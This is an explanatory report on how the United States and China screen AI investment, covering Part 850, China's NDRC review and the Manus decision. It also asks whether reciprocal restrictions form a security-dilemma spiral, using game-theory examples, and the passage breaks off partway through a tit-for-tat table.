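# Whether reciprocal screening of AI investment between the United States and China leads to a technology spiral

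## How governments screen AI deals, and what a spiral would be

Investment screening is government review of cross-border deals on national security grounds, with the power to block a deal, attach conditions to it or undo it. The United States and China both screen deals in artificial intelligence (AI). Inbound screening covers foreign investment in a country's companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, does this in the United States. In China, an office inside the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, does it. China has reviewed foreign takeovers since 2011, and the United States began decades earlier. Outbound screening covers a country's own money, technology or people going into companies abroad. Outbound limits on AI are much newer. The US rules took effect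 in January 2025, and Congress wrote them into law that December in the COINS Act.

Export controls are a separate tool, though they often affect the same companies. They prohibit sending a good, software or technology to certain buyers without a licence, whoever paid for it. Screening examines who owns the shares in a deal, who sits on the board, and what knowledge is transferred with the investment.

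Some AI deals fall under export controls rather than investment screening. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account with ties to Chinese state television explained that foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website or app, but that handing over the model or running it on servers abroad would need approval. Neither changes who owns a company, so investment screening doesn't apply. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) excluded licensing and consulting contracts from the outbound investment rules unless the parties use them to evade those rules. An American who sells technical advice to a Chinese AI company without taking shares needs to consider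 export controls instead.

### One deal, two governments

Suppose a California venture fund wants to buy 15% of an AI start-up. The engineers work in Beijing and the founders are Chinese citizens, but the fund would be buying shares in a Singapore holding company that owns the Beijing business.

The US Treasury does not review individual purchases to decide whether they may go ahead, so "screening" is a slightly misleading word for the American system. Under the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), known as Part 850, the fund itself must determine whether the deal is illegal, legal with a notice to the government, or outside the rules. The fund is responsible for its mistakes, including missing facts that a diligent inquiry would have found.

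Part 850 sets no minimum percentage for a direct purchase of private shares, though it has exceptions for publicly traded shares and for some passive holdings through funds.

A Singapore parent matters more, but it does not by itself take the start-up outside the rules. Under Part 850 the parent counts as Chinese if its managers run it from China, or if Chinese citizens who are not US citizens or permanent residents hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power of its board. A parent that is not Chinese under those tests is still covered if it holds an interest in a Chinese AI developer that accounts for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. The start-up as described is covered on several of these grounds.

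If the founders instead sold down to 40%, gave up control of the board, and moved the head office and most of the spending to Singapore, the fund could probably buy, provided it had no reason to know that its money was meant for Beijing. The Treasury's worked examples show that a single fact can change the result. In one example the purchase is legal. In the next, the only difference is that the prospectus mentions raising money for Chinese subsidiaries, and the rules apply.

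Then comes the AI itself. Part 850 sorts systems partly by purpose and partly by the number of computing operations used in training:

- Above 10^25 operations, the investment is illegal. The line drops to 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data.
- Above 10^23, the investment is legal but the fund must notify the Treasury.
- Systems intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use are off limits whatever their size.
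- Systems intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots require at least a notice.

A notice-only deal also becomes illegal if the company is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. If the start-up is not on the list, sells office software and trained its best model with 3 × 10^24 operations, the fund may buy and must file a notice within 30 days after closing. The fund will receive an acknowledgement and may be asked some questions.

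When the rules came out, the Treasury put the maximum civil fine at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Officials can also force a sale. In July 2026 the department fined a US company $200,000 because a subsidiary had not reported a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to the Associated Press story *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (ABC News, 2026).

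Little of this screening is public. The Treasury must keep filings confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and it publishes no list of the Chinese companies concerned. It received about 100 notices in the first 21 months, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). When it wrote Part 850, the department had assumed up to 318 a year. The rules may have deterred investors, or the estimate may have been far too high, since the department had called it a theoretical maximum. The count alone is not enough to tell which.

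The 2026 document proposes replacing Part 850, and under it the imaginary deal's status would no longer depend on computing power. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a ban on investing in covered Chinese companies that develop any AI system, with no computing threshold. The Singapore parent would also have fewer ways to avoid the rules. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the new test would cover companies under Chinese "control or direction" by contract as well as by ownership, and would consider where a company does its main business. Rhodium, a research firm, thinks this is likely a response to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. Comments close on December 7, 2026, and the statute requires a final rule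 by March 13, 2027. Part 850 applies until then.

In China, officials do decide on individual deals. The NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) cover direct and indirect foreign investment, so investing through a Singapore company does not by itself take a deal out of scope. In military sectors, the parties must file for any foreign stake. In other sensitive fields, such as key technologies or important information technology, they must file if the foreign investor gains "actual control". An investor has actual control if it holds at least half the equity, if it holds a smaller stake whose votes have a major influence on the board, or if any other arrangement gives it a major influence over business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

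A passive 15% stake probably needs no filing, but one that comes with a board seat, a veto over the budget and a say in who becomes chief scientist probably does. The Measures do not define "key technologies" or "major influence". Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* (2020), a newsletter commentary, points out that they also set no monetary threshold, and that a competitor could use the article that lets members of the public propose a review.

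Once the parties file, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal, 30 more for an ordinary review, and 60 more for a special review if security concerns remain, or about five months in all. Officials can extend the special review without a stated limit. Time the parties spend supplying documents doesn't count, and the review period restarts if they change the deal. The parties may not close in the meantime. The office can approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must sell what they acquired and restore the earlier position. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, the decision is final.

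*NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes screening as less orderly in practice than in the written rules. Companies sound out officials before filing, and deals that look risky are restructured or quietly dropped, so the public sees few formal prohibitions. The office must give the parties a written decision but doesn't have to explain it to anyone else, and it published one sentence when it blocked the US company Meta's purchase of Manus in 2026.

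If the start-up recently moved from Beijing to Singapore, its founders may also need China's permission for the structure before any American invests. China's outbound rules now cover sending technical experts abroad and running training there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

If a Chinese fund instead wants 15% of a California AI company, the screening falls to CFIUS. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that the committee reviews a small subset of foreign investments, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign investor control. Since 2018 it can also review minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions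 or access to non-public technical information. Buying through a US-registered company does not avoid screening if foreign nationals control that company, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns.

Many CFIUS filings are voluntary, but the committee can review a deal that nobody filed, even years later. A full case can take 45 days of review and 45 of investigation, plus a short extension in extraordinary circumstances. The committee can clear the deal or negotiate conditions. Only the President, who has 15 days to decide, can prohibit a deal or order a sale. Filings are confidential here too. Geopolitechs considers the American system more formal than the Chinese one, with clearer rules and precedents.

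### What an investor brings besides money

A 15% stake can matter to a government even if the company could raise the same sum elsewhere, because the investor may bring more than money. The Treasury says US investments often carry "intangible benefits": standing and prominence, managerial help, access to networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to more financing. A start-up with a famous fund among its shareholders can more easily hire a senior researcher or get a meeting with a large customer. A partner who has watched twenty similar companies grow can also warn the founders about mistakes they are about to make.

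The rules in Part 850 follow from this argument. They usually allow investors to buy listed shares, since the company never meets those shareholders. They do not cover ordinary loans, but they do cover loans that let the lender appoint directors or share in the profits. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further. He told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

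Chinese officials also worry about know-how, but they fear losing it. The NDRC test for control includes influence over a company's staff and technology, and Geopolitechs cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that China was considering requiring leading AI start-ups to get approval before taking US investment, to keep sensitive technology from foreign investors. US officials can therefore see a stake in a Chinese start-up as help for China, while Chinese officials see the same stake as a way for technology to leak out. If China forbids its start-ups to take American money, that is a weak form of retaliation, because the US government was already trying to stop such investment.

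The US Treasury concedes that investors from other countries, including countries that are not US allies, may step in where its outbound rules stop Americans from investing, and that it cannot easily measure the effect. US business groups also worry that foreign firms will take the market share that American firms give up. Sceptics of the rules argue that AI developers in China lack other things more than money. If advanced chips and experienced researchers are the bottleneck, more investment changes little, whatever its source. Know-how can also move without investment, since a consulting contract falls outside the outbound rules.

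The disagreement is over whether the extras are as easy to replace as the cash. A Gulf fund can match the $30 million. The introductions may be much harder to match, but that depends on the start-up. One that sells to Chinese customers and hires from Chinese universities may have little use for contacts in California.

### Three ways this could go

In this report, a technology spiral is a series of restrictions, each prompted by the last, that widens controls and speeds up rival technology programmes. According to the theory behind it, mutual fear drives the process even if neither side wants gains beyond its own safety. In a one-sided contest, by contrast, one government is ambitious, and restraint by the other invites more pressure while firmness contains it. In a stable bargain, both sides accept limits and keep them because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them.

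Tit-for-tat headlines are poor evidence for a spiral, because two governments can tighten at the same time for their own reasons. In October 2026, for example, China published draft controls on 23 AI technologies a few days before the Treasury proposed its ban on AI investments, so the Chinese draft cannot have been a reply to the American proposal. The American proposal does not need a Chinese trigger either, since Congress had already set a deadline for the rule. A longer chain of events may still connect the two, but that would have to be shown. Governments may also imitate each other. When China issued its inbound Measures in 2020, Pekingnology records, its officials pointed to recent screening laws in the United States, the European Union and Australia, and presented their own as normal practice.

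Good evidence for a spiral would be a restriction that officials would not have adopted without the other side's move, followed by a counter-move. One round of retaliation is not enough. There should also be signs that the restrictions sped up the rival's AI effort, such as new state money or a switch to domestic suppliers that would not otherwise have happened.

If the contest is one-sided and firmness contains it, pressure should bring concessions or at least a lull, and easing should bring new demands. The restricted country's programme should also slow down, or its government should drop some of its aims. It would be strong evidence against this view if, each time one side relaxed its restrictions, the other did the same.

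A lull in new restrictions is ambiguous, though, because a bargain also produces one. In a bargain, unlike in other lulls, both governments forgo restrictions they could have imposed, and they keep to those limits after a provocation or a change in which side has the advantage.

The current truce offers a test of the three accounts. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in 2025 to ease tensions, and in September 2026 they extended the arrangement into January, the Associated Press reported. The Treasury proposed its rule during the truce. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce, which runs its export controls, objected strongly and reserved the right to respond, according to People's Daily Online's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026). Such objections are easy to make and fit all three accounts. If China imposed a new restriction that its officials tied to the final rule, and the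 United States then responded, that would suggest a spiral. If China did not retaliate against the rule and kept its side of the truce, a spiral would look less likely, and the next question would be whether the United States had given up anything in return.

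## When defensive measures provoke a rival: the spiral model and its critics

The idea of a spiral comes from the study of war. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new reasons to worry. Herz called this the "security dilemma", and in his account it can arise even if no group wants conquest.

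Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the problem with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves his post to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the others a reason to leave too.

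Governments have a further problem, because many of the things that make one country safer make another less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a friendly government today guarantees little about the next one. (Formal models of bargaining call this a commitment problem.)

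Jervis thought the dilemma is worst when officials don't know they are in one. A government that believes its own peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". An American official who is sure that an investment ban concerns only weapons may likewise take a Chinese protest as a sign of guilt.

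Officials can also reason their way into a race by overlooking an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reckoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built alone, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so he concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither country built, and he called the British line defensive and the Russian line offensive although they ran through the same region.

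In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted this account, the spiral model, with the deterrence model. If fear drives the other side, as in the spiral model, a government should keep its restrictions narrow, explain them and offer to trade them away, but if ambition drives it, as in the deterrence model, the government should be firm.

Charles Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) lists the deterrence model's assumptions. The adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and knows that the defender is not a threat. It interprets concessions as a lack of resolve and expects a government that gives way on one issue to give way on others. Someone who favours broad AI restrictions on these grounds therefore has to believe all of this about China, not just that it is ambitious. That includes believing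 that Chinese officials do not really fear the United States.

Glaser added a type of state that Jervis's two models leave out, the insecure greedy state, which is both afraid and ambitious. Pressure may restrain such a state's ambition while increasing its fear, and a concession can ease its fear while encouraging its ambition. Many people who argue about China's motives treat fear and ambition as alternatives, but a state can have both.

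### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict investment in a rival's AI companies. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for that government. They are invented, but they follow the same order as in the stag hunt.

| | The rival refrains | The rival restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **The government refrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The government restricts** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival refrains. Refraining is then worth 4*p* on average, and restricting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Refraining is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 2/3. A government that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome will therefore still restrict if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will refrain.

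Suppose the rival is either a security seeker or a greedy state. A security seeker has the payoffs in the table and refrains. A greedy state always restricts, because it would rather restrict alone than share in mutual restraint. The government starts out 80% confident that it faces a security seeker, which is above 2/3, so it refrains.

Then the rival issues a broad rule. A greedy state would do this 90% of the time, and a security seeker 30% of the time. Out of 100 possible rivals, 80 are security seekers, and 24 of those would issue the rule. The other 20 are greedy, and 18 of those would. So 24 of the 42 rivals that issue the rule, or about 57%, are security seekers. The government's confidence that its rival is a security seeker has fallen below 2/3, so it stops refraining.

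If the rule is narrow, security seekers might issue it 60% of the time. Then 48 security seekers and 18 greedy states would issue it, so about 73% of the states issuing it (48 of 66) would be security seekers. The government is more worried than before, but it still refrains.

Nobody in this example is paranoid or misreads anything. Andrew Kydd reached the same conclusion more generally in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), using a formal model of an arms race between states unsure of each other's aims. Escalation rationally increases fear even among unbiased observers, because ambitious states escalate more often than peaceful ones. Kydd also studied when security seekers can risk holding back to calm the other side. In the example, if the rival could have issued the broad rule but didn't, confidence would rise from 80% to about 97%.

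If the government starts out 80% confident that its rival is a security seeker, it refrains from reacting to a new rule as long as security seekers are at least half as likely as greedy states to issue it. This means its confidence must stay above about 67%. Two narrow rules in a row lower it to 64% if the government treats them as separate pieces of evidence, so several modest rules can provoke the same reaction as one sweeping rule. Officials who add one reasonable restriction a year may be surprised when the reaction comes after the second or third.

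The result also depends on how bad it is to be the only one that refrains. If that outcome is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and restraint survives even the broad rule. If it is worth −2, the threshold rises to 80%, and the government is close to abandoning restraint before its rival has done anything. Jervis thought the danger of refraining alone drove the security dilemma more than anything else, since a country that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He noted that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to have better-protected missiles because they thought a less vulnerable rival would be calmer. By the same logic, Chinese progress in making its own chips could reduce Chinese fear of American restrictions. But Jervis added that a protected rival can also misbehave more safely.

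In the example, each government decides once, whereas real governments meet again and can punish a breach later. The example also has only two kinds of rival and leaves out allies and companies. Its result depends entirely on the 30% and 60% figures, which nobody has measured.

The simplification most favorable to restraint is that a security seeker always refrains. In reality, it refrains only if it also trusts the other government. If there is a 10% chance that a security-seeking rival is too suspicious to refrain, the 73% chance that the rival refrains falls to about 65%, and restraint ends after a narrow rule too.

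### What makes a screening rule look defensive

In the example, a narrow rule is less alarming because a government that wants only safety might well issue it. Jervis asked the corresponding question about weapons, using two variables. One is whether attack is easier than defence. The other is distinguishability, or how far an observer can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. The dangerous case is when attack is easier and looks the same as defence. When attack and defence look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, and the security dilemma almost disappears. When they look alike but defence is stronger, the dilemma is milder, because a country gains more safety from its own arms than its neighbour loses.

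Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep the other side out of your territory but cannot enter theirs. A fortress comes close, and so does inbound screening. If the US government refuses to let a Chinese fund buy a chip designer in Texas, the fund is no worse off than before it made the bid. Outbound screening and export controls are harder to classify because they act on companies in the other country. American officials can argue that declining to help a rival's army is not an attack on it. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, finds no agreement among scholars on how to classify these measures. An export control protects a country's valuable assets but also damages another country's industry.

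Even measures that look defensive can have offensive uses. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the anti-aircraft missiles that covered its troops, although anti-aircraft missiles look about as defensive as a weapon can. China's inbound investment screening also looked defensive until officials used it against the Manus deal, after the company had left for Singapore.

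How defensive a rule looks depends a good deal on its scope. The Treasury's 2026 proposal drops the computing threshold, so it would cover a company that makes office software. The change may have practical reasons, such as the difficulty of checking a start-up's computing figures, but the old rule was easier to explain as a precaution against military AI.

Any government can claim a defensive purpose, so the claim is credible only if the details of the rule match it. The American exemption for listed shares matches the Treasury's stated worry about know-how and contacts. The Manus decision is one sentence long, with no details that outsiders could compare with a claimed purpose.

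Both countries' rules also reach companies registered abroad. Each government sees its own rules as a sensible way to stop companies from avoiding screening by registering in Singapore, but to the other government they look like a claim of authority over companies abroad.

A restriction that officials can easily suspend does less damage if the suspicion behind it turns out to be wrong, and it gives them something to trade. But if they can abandon restraint just as easily, a rival has little reason to rely on it. Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling*, an essay on the events of 2019, suggested that the United States could reassure China by passing laws that made clear when it would interfere in markets for security reasons. The COINS Act is such a law for outbound investment, and it requires the Treasury to issue new rules. However, a statute can just as easily make restrictions hard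 to lift.

How much fear a rule causes also depends on what it can achieve. American money is probably easier to replace than advanced chips, so investment limits alone would probably put the two countries in Jervis's milder case, in which each can protect itself without hurting the other very much. But officials in Beijing have little reason to judge an investment ban separately from the chip controls that came before it.

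### Telling a civilian AI company from a military one

Unlike a tank, which has one main use, an AI model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and its developer may not know which customers will use it for which purpose. Kot calls the ability to tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones "dual-use distinguishability". Kot says that most writers on the subject look for it in the technology itself, but that it also depends on the country.

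It matters how far the state can direct private business. If officials can pressure a company to hand over its technology, a foreign observer learns little from the company's sales to shops and hospitals. It also matters how closely the civilian and military industries work together, since a civilian invention is more likely to end up in a weapon if the same firms and laboratories serve both.

Kot applies this to China and traces how US policy changed. From the 1990s the United States generally allowed exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That policy required American officials to identify civilian buyers, which became harder as Xi Jinping's government drew companies, laboratories and the army closer together. The United States moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting the whole country's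 access to some technologies, most visibly with the chip controls of October 2022.

This usefully corrects the worked example, where a broad rule was alarming because security seekers seldom issue one. If American officials can't tell Chinese companies apart, then even officials who want only safety will restrict all of them, and the 30% should be higher. At 60% the broad rule would be no more alarming than the narrow one. But that would reassure Chinese officials only if they saw Chinese companies as Washington does. They know much better than foreigners which companies work for the army, and an unnecessary restriction on a company that doesn't will look hostile to them.

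The thesis rests on a single case, as Kot admits, and examines only how Americans see China. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American companies. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures showed how much of the world's private data the US National Security Agency was collecting, and big American technology companies held much of the world's data. Kot also warns against assuming a neat contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China.

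Officials who have already decided that China is an enemy may also see military links everywhere, in which case their hostility would explain both the restrictions and the apparent difficulty of telling Chinese companies from the military. Kot raises this possibility as a subject for further research. A test would have to compare two countries that American officials found equally threatening but that differed in how easily outsiders could tell their companies from their armies.

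### A spiral over data

Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, gives a full account of a US–China spiral over the control of data rather than investment. Wang argues that both governments came to fear that foreigners could use data to interfere in their politics.

The Chinese government had long worried about liberal ideas from abroad, and the Snowden disclosures convinced it that the United States was exploiting the internet. From 2014 it put internet policy under one central body. It then required operators of critical networks to store important data in China and began taking small stakes in media and technology companies. A 1% stake could bring a board seat and the right to review content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had accepted this arrangement by 2021. Screening officials in both countries look for investors like this, whose influence is much larger than their shareholding.

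Other events alarmed American officials. Hackers stole the personal data of millions of federal employees in 2014 and 2015, and Russia interfered in the 2016 election. After that, Wang argues, officials began to see China's grip on its technology companies as a threat to the United States as well. They restricted Huawei, tried to ban TikTok and WeChat, and pressed allies to remove Chinese equipment from their networks. Chinese leaders took this as proof of hostility and worked harder on digital systems that did not depend on the United States, including payment systems and blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that are hard to alter.

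Much of this is plausible, and Wang's explanation of why the two governments were afraid is better than the usual remark about mutual distrust, but the order of events doesn't fit the argument as well. Wang dates the inclusion of blockchain in China's national plans to 2016, two years or more before the American restrictions that supposedly provoked it. Xi made it a strategic priority in late 2019, so American pressure may have accelerated the programme, but it did not start it. The American shift is also hard to fit to the argument, because by Wang's own account the US government tolerated tightening Chinese controls for several years and changed course after an action by Russia rather than China.

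Wang also cites a 2015 agreement in which Xi and President Obama set some rules on hacking, after which Chinese attacks fell sharply. Wang takes this as evidence that the rivalry was not inevitable. But the agreement came a year after the United States indicted five Chinese officers for stealing commercial secrets, and a supporter of the deterrence model would say that firmness worked.

The evidence for China's defensive motives comes largely from speeches by Xi and other official statements, which governments write for an audience. Wang works at China Foreign Affairs University, and a state research fund supported the article through a project on political infiltration and subversion. These ties are a reason for caution, as they would be in an American defence contractor's study of Chinese missiles. Wang does concede that China will probably use talk of "cyber sovereignty" as window dressing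 while it keeps collecting data abroad.

Lim and Ferguson describe a similar pattern in chips. China depended on foreign suppliers for about 90 percent of its chips, so it spent heavily on its own industry, tried to buy foreign companies and, according to the US government, stole designs. The United States responded by blocking acquisitions and cutting off Chinese companies, and the Chinese government then pushed harder for self-sufficiency. This sequence broadly fits the spiral model, but China's policy predated the American restrictions, and Lim and Ferguson do not estimate how much of the later spending would have happened anyway.

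### Reasons to doubt the spiral

Jervis himself became cautious about applying the theory. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001), he concluded that it fitted parts of the Cold War, especially the arms race after the mid-1960s, when leaders on both sides feared falling behind more than they hoped to get ahead. It did not fit the conflict as a whole, because the United States would gladly have kept the world as it was, while Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. Better diplomacy might have brought calmer periods but would not have ended the conflict, which ended after Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a class struggle.

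Even two countries that want only safety may be unable to both have it. Jervis gives the case of two states that each feel secure only with the larger army, and calls such situations a "deep" security dilemma. This seems to me the most serious objection to hopes for a stable bargain on AI. If American officials believe that the United States must lead in AI to be safe, and Chinese officials believe the same about China, a narrower rule or a better explanation will not satisfy both. The chances of a bargain depend largely on whether the two governments really need to lead or could accept being close behind.

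Wang's account of China points to another deep dilemma, perhaps unintentionally. If the Chinese leadership sincerely fears the influence of liberal ideas on its own citizens, American restraint over investment does little to reassure it, because such restraint doesn't address that fear.

Other critics think one of the countries is simply greedy. Wang cites several American specialists, including Rush Doshi and Aaron Friedberg, who believe that China has a long-term strategy to displace the United States as the leading power. The same argument can be made about the leading power, that it cuts off a rising one to keep its place, whether or not the rising one is dangerous. Kot rejects accounts of this sort partly because they are fatalistic and give policymakers little to work with, but that doesn't show they are wrong.

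The two governments may also be responding very little to each other. Kot describes research by Hugo Meijer that explains American technology policy towards China as a struggle between three camps in Washington. One wants tighter controls, another wants more trade, and the third wants to stay ahead by innovating faster. If that is right, a change in who holds office in Washington matters more than a change in Chinese behaviour.

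There is also no general finding about conflict that settles the question. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) compiled the sequence of moves in 475 international crises over the past century and estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. They found support for neither the spiral nor the deterrence model in its classic form, and suspected that the same move has different effects in different circumstances. Their data cover military crises, with mobilisations, blockades and invasions, so they offer little direct evidence about investment rules that take a year to draft, but the results do suggest that neither model should be assumed true by default.

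### What would tell the accounts apart

All these accounts predict that restrictions will increase. Two frightened governments restrict each other. A greedy government keeps pushing, and its rival keeps restricting to contain it. Two governments absorbed in domestic politics may tighten in parallel because being tough on the other country is popular in both. Telling these accounts apart therefore requires evidence other than a rise in the number of rules per year.

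| What to look at | If both sides are afraid | If one side is greedy | If each side follows its own agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side eases a restriction unprompted | The other eases too, perhaps after a delay | The greedy side keeps its restrictions and asks for more | Nothing much changes |
| Timing | New rules follow the rival's moves, after the time needed to draft them | The greedy side acts when its rival is weak or distracted | New rules follow elections, budgets and statutory deadlines |
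| Proportionality | The response roughly matches the harm or the danger | The response goes well beyond it and brings other gains | The size depends on who won the argument at home |
| Earlier plans | Programmes start or speed up after the provocation | Ambitious programmes already exist and stay on course | Programmes already exist for domestic reasons |
| Private records | Officials worry about being cut off or cheated | Officials discuss what they can gain | Officials discuss ministries, voters and companies |

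Easing a restriction is the closest thing to an experiment, but one attempt may not settle much. Jervis expected frightened governments to suspect that a friendly gesture was a trick to make them lower their guard. In the worked example, confidence in the rival stood at 57% after the broad rule. If the rival then passes up a chance to issue another, the effect on confidence depends on how often a greedy state would do the same. If it would do so only 10% of the time, confidence rises to about 90%. If it would do so half the time, to lull the other side or because it had other priorities, confidence reaches only about 65% and the government still restricts. A gesture is convincing only if a greedy state would be very reluctant to make it. A pause in new rules during a trade truce that both countries want for commercial reasons doesn't prove much, because a greedy state could easily agree to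 it too.

A response that comes within days of a rival's measure was probably prepared beforehand. That doesn't rule out a spiral, since a frightened government plans for trouble. But the publication date is weak evidence of whether one measure provoked the other, and it would help to know when officials started drafting.

People have long judged whether a state's motives are defensive by whether its measures are proportionate to the threat. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, remarked that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so it could not need more weapons for defence. He was right to be suspicious, but the inference often fails because frightened governments take more precautions than they need. When the United States announced its chip controls in 2022, officials said the target was China's military, and one analyst whom Kot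 quotes thought the economic damage would be "well out of proportion" to that aim. Greed would explain the gap, but so would American officials' inability to tell which Chinese buyers were civilian. A better sign of their motives would be whether they accepted a narrower rule once they had a reliable way to tell.

Checking for earlier plans is probably the easiest test, because governments publish dated budgets and strategies. The results already count against the simplest version of Wang's argument. But an earlier plan shows only that the provocation did not create the programme, which may still have grown faster because of it. Signs of faster growth would include money added outside the normal budget cycle or a deadline moved forward.

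Jervis thought that behaviour alone would rarely settle the matter and that historians needed the archives. Those will not open for decades, so for now the evidence is leaks and memoirs. Wang uses the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, to show that US officials in 2018 believed China could put far more resources than Russia into meddling in American elections. If Bolton's account is accurate, the fear was real in Washington. Wang cites no comparable memoir from Beijing.

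## Formal models of bargains and of technology races

In a stag hunt, a government that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by cheating even when it is certain that the other will not. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how hard they race in AI and how far they restrict each other. In a year when both keep the limits, each gets a payoff of 3. If one breaks them alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break them, each gets 1. A government that expects to play only once should cheat, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If both expect this, both cheat and each gets 1.

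If they play every year, the threat of retaliation can hold them to the bargain. In the simplest version, a government keeps the limits until the other breaks them and then never keeps them again. Let *w* be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the limits is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that keeping the limits is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ 0.5.

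Most governments could probably meet that condition. But a lead in AI might be decisive, which would make cheating more attractive. If the cheat gets 11 instead of 5, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 11 − 10*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.8.

The weight also has to reflect the chance that the bargain collapses for some other reason. A government might value next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's but see a one-in-four chance that an election or a new leader will end the deal. Its effective weight is then 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. At that weight, the government would keep the limits if the prize were 5 and break them if it were 11.

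A worse possibility is that retaliation doesn't work. The prize is again 5, and *q* is the probability that cheating produces a lead so secure that the cheat collects 5 every year whatever the rival does. A government now keeps the bargain only if *w*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. With a weight of 0.9, it cheats once *q* is above about 44%, and once *q* reaches one half it cheats however patient it is.

Much therefore depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would be decisive. He argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as a person, would not give a country a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so the country still could not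 safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Abiri (2025), in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI close within months. If they are right, the prize is closer to 5 than to 11. But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon, and a government that wrongly expects a decisive lead has the same incentive to cheat as one that is right.

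### One misread move

Permanent retaliation deters well in theory, but a single mistake ends the bargain for good. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that this strategy is fragile when players sometimes err, because a slightly more forgiving one can replace it.

Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it keeps the limits at first and then copies the other side's last move. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, reports that this strategy won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments but is weak when players make mistakes.

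Suppose both governments play tit-for-tat and have kept the limits for years. Then Beijing misreads a routine American action as a breach.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the limits, but China sees a breach | Keeps the limits |
| 2 | Keeps the limits | Retaliates |
| 3 | Retaliates | Keeps the limits |
| 4 | Keeps the limits | Retaliates |

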